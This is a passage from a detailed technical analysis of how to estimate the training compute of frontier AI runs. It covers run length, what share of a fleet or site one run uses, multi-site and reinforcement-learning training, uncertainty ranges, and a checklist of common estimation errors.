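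A long training run does not always use a lot of compute, because developers with little hardware need more time to do the same amount of training. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and 3.8e24 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. ByteDance used slightly more compute, 3.9e24 FLOP, on a model it trained in 21 days.

Large developers may still have reasons to train for longer. For example, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* noted that a developer can resume training the same base model from a saved checkpoint with improved methods, so some training could continue through several upgrades. This weakens the case for waiting to start a run. It also makes run length harder to define, because the final model may include months of training done before anyone planned that model.

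The other reason is reinforcement learning, which can go on for as long as the model keeps improving. Adding chips shortens it less than it shortens pretraining, because each update has to wait for attempts to finish, and a long task takes time however many chips are available. The longest run in Epoch AI's data, at 296 days, used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Reinforcement learning for language models now also uses large clusters. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 2026) describes it for models of 3 trillion parameters on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips.

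### Lengths disclosed for 2025 and 2026

The recent disclosures vary more than the earlier ones. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, took 133 days. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Open Athena announced an open run on September 2 in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) and expected pretraining to finish on December 1, about 90 days later. Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for its Beam model.

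All of these runs used far less training compute than the largest runs. At an MFU of 35% of the BF16 peak and a goodput of 0.87, MAI-Base-2's pretraining comes to about 4e25 FLOP, twice GPT-4's total. Marin's run, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5e24 FLOP. This evidence therefore doesn't rule out that runs near 1e27 FLOP last much longer.

A published length can also cover different stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small Italian model, breaks its training down in unusual detail:

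| Stage | Time | GPU-hours | Average GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23 days | 235,000 | 426 |
| Long-context training | 20 hours | 2,000 | 100 |
| Mid-training | 7 days | 12,000 | about 64 |
| Post-training | 10 days | 4,000 | 17 |

The run used at most 512 GPUs, and its four stages together took about 41 days. Multiplying these gives 504,000 GPU-hours, about twice the actual total of 253,000. Pretraining took just over half of the time but 93% of the GPU-hours. Even during pretraining, the average number of GPUs in use was 17% below the maximum.

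### When the site grows during the run

The same problem arises in reverse when a developer adds chips during a run. The capacity in the formula should be the average in use over the run, which can differ greatly from the site's capacity on the first or last day. If the new chips are of a different type, the average should be in H100e.

Suppose a site starts with 1 million H100e and doubles its capacity every seven months, the pace at which the record for the largest site has been growing. After t months it has 2^(t/7) million. Over a run of m months, the average in millions is

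(2^(m/7) − 1) ÷ (0.693 × m/7)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A 100-day run lasts 3.3 months, so the site ends it with 1.38 million H100e and averages 1.18 million. Using the final size would overestimate training compute by 17%. In a nine-month run, the site reaches 2.44 million and averages 1.61 million, and the same mistake costs 51%.

If both runs end on the same day, the nine-month run supplies 2.1 times as much compute as the 100-day run. It is 2.7 times as long, but it starts when the site is smaller. A full-year run would supply 2.5 times as much, and with growth this fast, no run ending that day could supply more than 3.6 times as much, however early it started. If both runs instead start on the same day, the nine-month run supplies 3.7 times as much, because it also has 37% more capacity on average, but it finishes almost six months later.

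Real sites grow in steps, as each building starts up. If a site has 200,000 chips and another 100,000 join on day 60 of a 100-day run, the run uses an average of 240,000 chips. Epoch AI believes that developers can add chips midway with some engineering effort, but they may prefer to use a new building for experiments or the next model.

### A range for projections

A defensible range for pretraining a frontier model is 60 to 180 days, with a middle value of 100. The middle value is based on the six large runs from 2023 to 2025. MAI-Base-2's run took less than 60 days, but it used far less compute than a frontier run in 2026 probably would. The upper end leaves room for some of the growth that Emberson and Edelman projected. An estimate beyond nine months needs specific evidence.

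The range is in calendar days, from the first step of pretraining to the last. It includes stops for failures, since goodput accounts for those separately. It excludes earlier test runs and the gap between the end of training and the release, which a forecaster working back from a release date has to subtract.

Reinforcement learning needs its own duration estimate because it runs at a much lower MFU than pretraining and often on a different number of chips. A range of 30 to 90 days is a reasonable guess, though it is based on little more than Beam's four weeks. With the middle MFU values for the two stages, 50 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips add only about 10% to the compute of a 100-day pretraining run. Treating all 150 days as pretraining would add 50%.

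## How much of the hardware one run gets

Run share, the fraction of a pool of chips used for one run, depends heavily on which pool the analyst counts. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, equal to 32% of the 100,000-H100 cluster Meta had built in late 2024. The share is smaller if the pool also includes Meta's other chips. Epoch AI has estimated how many of those Meta had at the end of 2024.

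| Pool | Size | Behemoth's share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's new training cluster | 100,000 H100s | 32% |
| Chips available to Meta's AI lab | 248,000 H100e | 13% |
| All of Meta's working AI chips | 562,000 H100e | 6% |
| All AI chips Meta owned | 829,000 H100e | 4% |

All four percentages describe the same run. A forecaster who applied the 32% to every chip Meta owned would overestimate Behemoth's hardware eightfold.

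Published figures often give the share of a year's research spending that goes to final training runs. That share can't replace any of the percentages in the table, which describe the chips in use at one time rather than spending over a whole year.

### What final runs cost, compared with all research

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their spending on all research and development (R&D) compute. The R&D total also includes experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

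| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion in 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million, October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million, July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. OpenAI's total comes from press reports. None of the three published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from training compute:

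cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For example, a run of 1e24 FLOP on H800s at an MFU of 25% takes 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But Denain and Wu allow prices from $1.50 to $3 and a pretraining MFU from 15% to 35%. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, so the percentages are too uncertain to justify their decimal places.

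Developers pay for a model's research some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released about three months later. For OpenAI, Epoch AI counted the models released from April 2024 to March 2025, including GPT-4.5.

Each percentage covers several models, so no single run got that much. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo research. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, since its R&D figure leaves out the cost of hardware it owns.

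If a developer's largest run never led to a release, the final-run percentage would miss it entirely.

Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. If final runs had twice the MFU of experiments, 10% of the spending would buy 18% of the FLOP. Spending is still the more useful measure for estimating run share, because a rented chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle.

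The share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs may have fallen since 2024. According to Epoch AI, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, although the final run used less. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to about $8 billion in 2025. If its final runs had cost $500 million again, they would have made up about 6% of that.

### From a share of the year to a share of the fleet

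Suppose a run uses a fraction f of a fleet for T days, and the fleet stays the same size all year. The run then uses this share of the year's compute:

s = f × T ÷ 365

Solving for f gives

f = s × 365 ÷ T

A run that takes 10% of the year's research compute and lasts 100 days uses 36.5% of the research fleet during that time. The share rises to 61% if the run lasts 60 days and falls to 20% if it lasts 180 days.

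A common mistake is to multiply the fleet by 10% and then by a run length of 100 days. The 10% already accounts for the run lasting only part of the year, so this counts the run's length twice. The result is 2.7% of the year's compute instead of 10%, too low by a factor of 3.65.

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about half of its compute went to R&D, so R&D had about 870,000 H100e. A run using 36.5% of these would have 318,000 H100e. At 17.5% of the FP8 peak and a goodput of 0.87, they would supply 8.3e26 FLOP in 100 days. Mistakenly using 10% instead of 36.5% would lower the estimate to 2.3e26 FLOP.

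The larger number applies only if one model received the whole 10%. If the largest run took half of the spending on final runs, it would get 18% of the research fleet and use 4.1e26 FLOP. For MiniMax, the conversion gives 82% of the research fleet, which is hard to believe for one run. MiniMax more likely trained several models, partly at different times.

Fleets also grow during the year. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3× a year. The formula then needs another factor:

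f = s × (365 ÷ T) × (average fleet over the year ÷ average fleet during the run)

If a research fleet triples over the year at a constant percentage growth rate, its average size is 1.82 times its size on January 1. It averages 1.17 times that size in the first 100 days and 2.59 times in the last 100. A 100-day run that takes 10% of the year's compute therefore needs 57% of the fleet at the start of the year but 26% at the end.

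These are all fractions of the research fleet. They are smaller as fractions of the whole fleet, which includes the chips that serve customers. OpenAI spent $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute bill on R&D in 2024, or 74%, so 36.5% of the research fleet was 27% of the whole fleet. With R&D at half of the total, as in 2025, 36.5% of the research fleet would be 18% of the whole fleet.

Other developers divide their compute differently. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. If research got two thirds of the compute, a run using 36.5% of the research fleet would use 24% of Anthropic's whole fleet.

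### Who else uses the chips

A company can have far more chips than its AI lab can use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each of five labs used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
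| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

Google owned about 5 million H100e, three times as many as DeepMind used. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of these were running. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs DeepMind's Gemini model for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.

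The 46% figure is uncertain, with a range of about a third to two thirds. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. Epoch AI thinks this is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business, because the small remainder would have to both serve Gemini to consumers and run Google's other products.

Meta's AI lab competes for chips mainly with the company's recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch AI assumes that the lab received just over half of Meta's working chips in 2025, with a range of 33% to 80%. Commentators estimated in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta said early that year that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending included things other than AI chips, so the statement doesn't show how the chips were divided.

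A developer may be unable to train on some of the chips that serve its models. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models from their own data centers. Serving those customers used roughly 10% of the compute Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic may not be able to move those chips to research.

SpaceX rents out large parts of its Colossus sites to other AI developers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates to be about another 280,000 H100e. Reflection has a deal for $150 million a month.

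Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. The Anthropic and Google deals cover at least 40% of that, leaving SpaceXAI with no more than 840,000 H100e until Colossus 2 expands. A total across companies' fleets will also be too high if it counts Colossus 1 for both its owner and its tenant.

Estimates that start from worldwide chip sales need an even larger deduction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other kinds of AI, such as image generation and robotics.

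### How much of a site

Announcements usually describe a site, so the most useful figure would be the fraction of a site's hardware used for one run, but there is little evidence about it. Behemoth's 32% is the clearest figure, but Epoch AI isn't certain how Meta used the 100,000-chip cluster. Meta may have run something larger there without disclosing it, and it never released Behemoth.

An earlier case gives a higher share. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s and had announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each. If the run took place on one of them, it used about two thirds of the cluster.

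xAI may have used almost all of a site for Grok 3. With the middle values for MFU and goodput, supplying Grok 3's 3.5e26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 150,000 H100s. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 chips in September 2024 to an estimated 200,000 by February 2025, when the model came out, so its average size over the run was probably close to 150,000. This is weak evidence, because the estimate of 3.5e26 may itself assume that most of the cluster took part.

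A high run share makes more sense for a company with a new cluster and few customers. As more people use its models, serving them takes chips away from training, unless the company has other sites for that work. If a developer shares a site with other tenants, the analyst should subtract those tenants' chips before applying a run share.

### Runs across several buildings

A run can also use more chips than one building or site holds. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, close together and possibly on one campus. It roughly estimates that the run used only 20 to 200 MW in total. Gemini 2.5 therefore shows that a run can span several buildings, but doesn't show that it can span distant sites.

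Nvidia tested a longer distance in 2025, when it trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Meta is building permanent links between AI chips in different buildings and regions. It describes a network layer with a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits (16 to 48 million gigabits) a second between each pair of regions. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, add that Meta has built regional networks for even longer distances.

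*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also developing networks to connect clusters across regions. Microsoft plans to link its large AI data centers so that they can train models together.

Links inside a building are still much faster. In Meta's design, the chips in a building could typically send 4.5 times as much data as the connection to the shared layer can carry, so the software has to keep most communication inside each building. Long cables also need switches with more memory, because a lot of data is still in transit when a switch signals for a pause.

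### Could distant sites train one model?

Epoch AI argues that large pretraining runs don't need all their chips in one place, though many people in the field believe they do. It worked through a hypothetical 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable.

Each site would act as one replica, as in Meta's test of fault-tolerant training, and process a share of every batch proportional to its computing capacity. The sites exchange data only once per step, so the effect on training speed depends on how long that exchange takes compared with the step.

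Epoch AI first calculates how long a step lasts. Larger batches mean fewer steps, and so fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch does little to improve what the model learns from it. Epoch AI puts this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would then need about 1.8 million steps, and each step could take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.

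Epoch AI wants the exchange to add no more than 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second. A signal in optical fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, so it needs 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, and at 16 bits each, the updates come to about 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits a second carries them in 190 milliseconds. The two delays total a little under 220 milliseconds.

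The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million for laying the cable and $120 million for switches. That is small next to Epoch AI's estimates of $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The assumed bandwidth seems realistic, since even the low end of the range for Meta's links is more than twice 6 petabits a second. Today's models also need less bandwidth. Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, so sending its updates would take about 2 milliseconds at 16 petabits a second. Training steps can also be longer, and they took around 20 seconds in Meta's test on 98,000 H100s.

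The assumed batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is less well supported, since Epoch AI extrapolated it from published experiments and it is 17 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3. If the largest useful batch were only 110 million tokens, the run would need ten times as many steps, each lasting less than half a second. An exchange of 220 milliseconds would then add about 45% to the training time. A faster link would reduce this, but the 24 milliseconds the signal spends in the cable would still add 5%.

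These percentages are worst cases, because the sites can begin sending updates for some layers while still calculating the others, which reduces the delay.

The practical obstacles may be harder to estimate than the network speed. Every long link adds a point of failure, and saving checkpoints and scheduling work become more complicated. Building the network would require permits in several states. Epoch AI's calculation also assumes that each site can coordinate its own chips. A single campus is the safer choice if future training methods need more communication.

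The main reason to accept these difficulties is electricity. Epoch AI found gas power plants with a few hundred megawatts of spare capacity each, but none with several gigawatts. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers to one very large one, because a small customer would be easier to replace if it left.

Epoch AI expects developers to choose single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, and to spread runs over distant sites mainly above 10 GW. For projections to 2027, its argument is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what developers will do.

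### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication between sites. A distant site can generate attempts with its own copy of the model and send back the text, which is small. It also needs a new copy of the parameters from time to time. For a model with 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a copy is 32 terabits. Sending it takes 32 seconds at one terabit a second, or 53 minutes on a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second.

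The second delay would be far too long for pretraining, because the sites exchange updates at every step. In reinforcement learning it may be tolerable if the model can learn from slightly outdated attempts, as Beam did. That makes older or smaller sites useful to a run even if they could not take part in its pretraining.

But such sites add less training compute per chip than sites used for pretraining, because MFU is much lower in reinforcement learning, and probably lowest on chips that only generate attempts. A developer could double a run's chips this way and raise its total FLOP by much less than 100%.

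### Ranges for projections

For a site that one developer uses mainly for training, a reasonable range for run share during pretraining is 0.3 to 1, with a middle value of 0.6. Behemoth is near the bottom of that range, Llama 3.1 405B near the middle and Grok 3 probably near the top. The range is based on three runs by two companies, so a contract or a statement from the developer about a particular site should override it.

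If the hardware counted is a developer's whole fleet, including the chips that serve customers, a more appropriate share for one run is 10–40%, with a middle value of 20%. OpenAI's research spending implies 18–27% if one model received all of the final-run compute, and less if several shared it. A run early in a year of rapid growth could need about 40%. Behemoth used 13% of the chips available to Meta's AI lab, which is also within the range.

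Anthropic's hardware gives a rough check on whether the fleet and site ranges are consistent. At the end of 2025 the company used about 1.19 million H100e, including about 470,000 at New Carlisle. A run using 20% of the fleet would have 238,000 H100e, equal to about half of New Carlisle's total, which is close to the middle value for site share.

The fleet range also helps in judging runs across several sites. If a projection assigns all the chips at three of a developer's campuses to a single run, the analyst should compare that total with the developer's whole fleet. A share far above 0.4 would require the developer to give up much of its other research, or stop serving some customers, during the run.

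## A full estimate for a one-gigawatt site, with its uncertainty

The estimate below is for one pretraining run at a hypothetical site with one gigawatt of facility power, filled with GB200s that are all running before training starts. The developer uses the site mainly for training. Such a site would cost about $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's cost model.

### The central case

The owner is unspecified, so the calculation uses a peak PUE of 1.3, halfway between the defaults of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI got the 1.4 by averaging the Uptime Institute's 1.44 for data centers over 30 MW and SemiAnalysis's 1.35 for AI data centers. Each GB200 needs 2,090 watts of IT power.

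| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 | 769 MW |
| Chips at the site | 769 MW ÷ 2,090 W | 368,000 |
| Chips in the run | × run share of 0.6 | 221,000 |
| Combined peak rate | × 2.5e15 FLOP/s (BF16) | 5.5e20 FLOP/s |
| Speed while training | × MFU of 0.35 | 1.9e20 FLOP/s |
| Average speed, stops included | × goodput of 0.85 | 1.6e20 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) | 1.4e27 FLOP |

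The result is about 68 times the estimate for GPT-4 and 2.8 times the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. If every chip at the site were used for the projected run at the same goodput, the total would be 2.4e27 FLOP.

Fifty days of reinforcement learning on the same chips would raise the total to about 1.6e27. Reinforcement learning adds between 3% and 39% across the plausible ranges for its length and MFU. The rest of the calculation covers pretraining only.

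Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run uses 3.7 million GPUs and reaches 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. A tenth of it would supply 5e27 FLOP, more than three times the central case. Both estimates use the same number of chips per gigawatt. About half of the gap, on a log scale, comes from a higher assumed speed per chip, because Epoch AI applies an MFU of 30% to the 8-bit peak, which equals 60% of the BF16 peak. The other half comes from using every chip for the full 100 days with no time lost.

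### A range for each factor

The lows and highs in the next table are meant as 90% intervals, so each factor has a 5% chance of falling below its range and a 5% chance of falling above it. They are judgments based on the evidence for each factor, not measurements.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 300,000 | 368,000 | 460,000 | 1.5 |
| MFU (share of BF16 peak) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
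| Goodput | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Run length | 60 days | 100 days | 180 days | 3.0 |
| Run share | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.3 |

The low chip count assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 and excludes spare chips. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report, Meta uses 64 of every 72 chips at Prometheus and keeps eight ready as replacements. Excluding the spares reduces the count from 342,000 chips to 304,000. The high count assumes the same number of chips per megawatt as Meta's 83,000-chip cluster, which needs about 180 MW of facility power.

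Newer tests support the MFU range. In NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results for the company's 26.08 software release, eight mixture-of-experts models reached 600 to 1,276 TFLOP/s per GB200 in an 8-bit format, with a median of 923. That range is 24–51% of the BF16 peak. The central case implies 875 TFLOP/s per chip, slightly below the median, which seems reasonable because the tests used at most 256 chips and the run would use 221,000. The fastest model, DeepSeek-V3, improved from 1,090 TFLOP/s with the 26.04 release to 1,276 with 26.08, so better software can affect the estimate as much as a wrong assumption about PUE.

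A large model that uses all its parameters for every token could exceed the range. The 26.04 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* gives 2,126 TFLOP/s for Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 256 GB200s, or 85% of the BF16 peak. A forecaster who expects a model like that should use a higher range.

The range for goodput is lower than for a run on 100,000 chips because a run on 221,000 chips would stop more often. Lee and colleagues report 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for Meta's improved fleet, which would mean a stop every 15 minutes for a run of this size. Meta is aiming for 100,000 GPU-hours, according to ServerNews, which would mean a stop every 27 minutes.

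A new site may do much worse at first. ServerNews reports that Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, or one per 192 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 221,000 chips would have stopped every three seconds. Meta took about a year to cut the rate by 99%, so a site's first months of full power may be of little use for a very large run.

### Why the lows should not all be multiplied together

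Multiplying the five low values gives 1.6e26 FLOP, and multiplying the five high values gives 8.5e27 FLOP. The high result is 52 times the low one, which makes the estimate look nearly worthless.

But the two extremes are far less likely than any one factor reaching its low or high. If the factors are independent and each has a 5% chance of being at or below its low, the chance that all five are is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Usually some factors will be higher than expected and others lower, so their errors partly cancel.

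A better method uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. For each factor, let

w = ln(high ÷ low)

be the width of its range on a log scale. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too. The variance of a normal distribution is proportional to the square of the width of its 90% interval, so the width W of the combined interval is

W = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄² + w₅²)

This assumes that each factor has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. Each factor is then as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by a factor of two, which suits factors that are multiplied together. Epoch AI uses lognormal ranges for many of the inputs to its estimates of developers' fleets.

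| Factor | w | w² | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run share | 1.20 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Run length | 1.10 | 1.21 | 32% |
| MFU | 0.92 | 0.84 | 22% |
| Working chips | 0.43 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Goodput | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Total | | 3.77 | |

The square root of 3.77 is 1.94, the width of the 90% interval in natural-log units. The interval extends a factor of e^0.97, or 2.6, on each side of the middle of the distribution. The middle is 1.2e27 FLOP, so the interval runs from 4.5e26 to 3.1e27 FLOP, a factor of 7 instead of 52.

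The median is slightly below the central case of 1.4e27 because the median of a lognormal range is the geometric mean of its ends. That gives 0.32 rather than 0.35 for MFU, and 0.55 rather than 0.6 for run share. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval. The method also assigns a 5% chance to run shares above 1, which are impossible, so the top of the interval is slightly too high.

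If a frontier pretraining run takes place at the site, there is about a 93% chance under these ranges that it would use more training compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

### Which factors matter, and how much that depends on the ranges

The last column of the table shows each factor's share of the variance, which is its w² divided by the total. Run share and run length, both of which the developer decides, together account for 70%. The number of chips a gigawatt can power, a physical quantity, accounts for 5%. Knowing the exact chip count would narrow the interval only from a factor of 2.64 either way to 2.58, while knowing the exact run share would narrow it to 2.14.

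These percentages reflect the ranges chosen as much as the facts, because widening the range for any factor makes that factor look more important. The next table repeats the calculation with two other ranges for run share. The range is 0.1 to 1 if nobody outside the company knows what the site is for, and 0.8 to 1 if the developer has said that nearly the whole site will work on the run.

| | Share 0.3–1 | Share 0.1–1 | Share 0.8–1 |
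|---|---|---|---|
| Run share | 38% | 70% | 2% |
| Run length | 32% | 16% | 51% |
| MFU | 22% | 11% | 35% |
| Working chips | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Goodput | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Middle estimate | 1.2e27 | 6.8e26 | 1.9e27 |
| 90% interval | 4.5e26–3.1e27 | 1.7e26–2.7e27 | 8.9e26–4.2e27 |

One statement from the developer could therefore change run share from the most important factor to the least important, and would raise the middle estimate by more than half.

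The estimate is just as sensitive to the range chosen for run length. The high value of 180 days is slightly below Epoch AI's range of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the longest run that makes economic sense. A more cautious forecaster might use 45 to 270 days. If the range for run share stayed as it was originally, run length would then account for 56% of the variance, and the interval would widen to between 3.8e26 and 4.2e27.

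The calculation also takes the gigawatt as given. Suppose it is an outside estimate as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, 80% of which should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which corresponds to a 90% interval of a factor of 1.54 either way. Adding power as a sixth factor widens the final interval from a factor of 2.6 to 2.9 either way, and power then accounts for about a sixth of the variance. Power is worth checking, but an analyst with limited time would usually learn more by looking for evidence of how the developer plans to use the site.

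### When the factors depend on each other

At least three pairs of factors are correlated, but the method so far treats all the factors as independent. Correcting for a pair with correlation r means adding 2 × r × w₁ × w₂ to the sum of squares before taking the square root. This widens the interval if r is positive and narrows it if r is negative.

The width of the interval depends on how run length correlates with the run's share of the chips. If a developer has already decided how much data to train on, using half the chips makes the run about twice as long, so longer runs would tend to have smaller shares. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the interval to between 5.4e26 and 2.6e27. But a developer that wants one very large model may give it both more chips and more time. A correlation of +0.5 widens the interval to between 3.8e26 and 3.6e27.

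There is too little evidence to say which effect is stronger, so treating the two as independent is a reasonable compromise. The value of 0.5 is also only illustrative. Epoch AI uses a correlation of 0.5 in a different setting, between the errors in its figures for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025.

**Run share and goodput.** A bigger run has more interruptions. With Meta's method of dropping one of 12 replicas after a failure, a 1.5-minute pause, and 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, goodput is about 92% on 30% of the site's chips, 85% on 60%, and 75% on all of them. Using the whole site instead of 30% therefore multiplies the chips by 3.3 but the training compute by only 2.7. This makes the top of the interval a little less likely than the calculation suggests, because it treats run share and goodput as independent.

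The dependence between number format and MFU causes the largest errors, so the table of ranges has no separate row for number format. Adding a factor of two for the choice between BF16 and FP8, while keeping the MFU range of 0.20 to 0.50, would raise the top of the interval from 3.1e27 to 4.7e27. It would also allow 2,500 TFLOP/s per chip, about twice the fastest of the eight mixture-of-experts results.

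In practice, MFU falls when the peak rate rises. In NVIDIA's tests, Llama 3.1 405B ran 1.35 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8, although the peak rate doubles. For Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on GB200s raised the speed by less than 2%, so MFU fell by almost half.

Comparing reported speeds across formats can be misleading. For GPT-OSS 120B on 64 GB200s, NVIDIA reports 433 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16 with the 26.04 release and 934 in an 8-bit format with the 26.08 release. The reported speed more than doubled, but tokens per second rose by only 80%. Dividing speed by tokens per second gives 2.7e10 FLOP per token in the older results and 3.3e10 in the newer ones, so NVIDIA seems to have changed how it counts the arithmetic for this model.

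The developer's size also limits run share. In the central case, the run uses about 560,000 H100e. This is 32% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and 47% of its estimate for Anthropic's, and 47% is a larger share than one run is likely to get. Both fleets have grown since, so the limit matters most for smaller developers and for sites that would make up most of a company's hardware.

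### A checklist of errors

Dividing the training compute by the number of chips in the run and by its length in days gives the useful work per chip per day, which can reveal several kinds of mistakes. In the central case this is 6.4e19 FLOP for a GB200. A value above 1.1e20 is more than a chip would do running nonstop at the speed of NVIDIA's fastest mixture-of-experts result, so it needs an explanation, such as a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

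The sizes in the next table are for GB200s and the central case.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating facility power as IT power | 1.2 to 1.4 times too high | About 2,090 W of facility power per chip, which leaves nothing for cooling |
| Dividing facility power by the chip's own rating | 2.3 times too high | 1,200 W per chip |
| Dividing average power use by peak power per chip | 20–40% too low | The source gives consumption over a period, not capacity |
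| Confusing two-chip modules with chips | Wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction | IT power per chip near 1,045 W or 4,180 W |
| Using the sparse peak rate | 2 times too high | A BF16 rate of 5,000 TFLOP/s per chip |
| Multiplying a BF16 MFU by another format's peak | 2 times too high for FP8, 4 times for NVFP4 | More than about 1,300 TFLOP/s per chip for a mixture-of-experts model |
| Counting downtime twice | 15% too low | The MFU is an average over all elapsed time, stops included |
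| Using a growing site's final size | 17% too high if capacity doubles every seven months | The date of the chip count is the end of the run or later |
| Leaving out run share | 1.7 times too high | Every chip at the site works on the run |
| Using a share of yearly compute as the run share | 3.65 times too low | The source gives the share of a year's spending |
| Reporting a speed as a total | Too low by a factor of millions | A result near 1e20 or 1e21 instead of 1e27 |

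## Testing the method on finished training runs

A finished run can test these values only if someone knows its training compute without calculating it from the chips, and few runs qualify. Many published estimates, including Epoch AI's for GPT-4, are calculated from the chips, so checking the formula against them mostly compares one set of guesses with another.

### Llama 3.1 405B by two routes

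Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its compute both ways. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.8e25 FLOP. The detailed count from Erben and colleagues, which adds attention, is 4.06e25 FLOP. MFU calculations usually include attention, so the second number is a fairer comparison with the hardware.

Meta used 16,384 H100s, which have a combined BF16 peak of 1.62e19 FLOP/s. It reported an MFU of 38–43%, and the run lasted 89 days according to Epoch AI's data. The table starts from these figures, with an MFU of 40%, and then adjusts them. The second row assumes that each interruption, one every 2.78 hours, wasted ten minutes.

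| Inputs | Hardware estimate | Compared with 4.06e25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 chips for 89 days, no time lost | 5.0e25 | 23% too high |
| The same, with 6% of the time lost | 4.7e25 | 15% too high |
| The same, with 14,200 chips on average | 4.06e25 | No gap |

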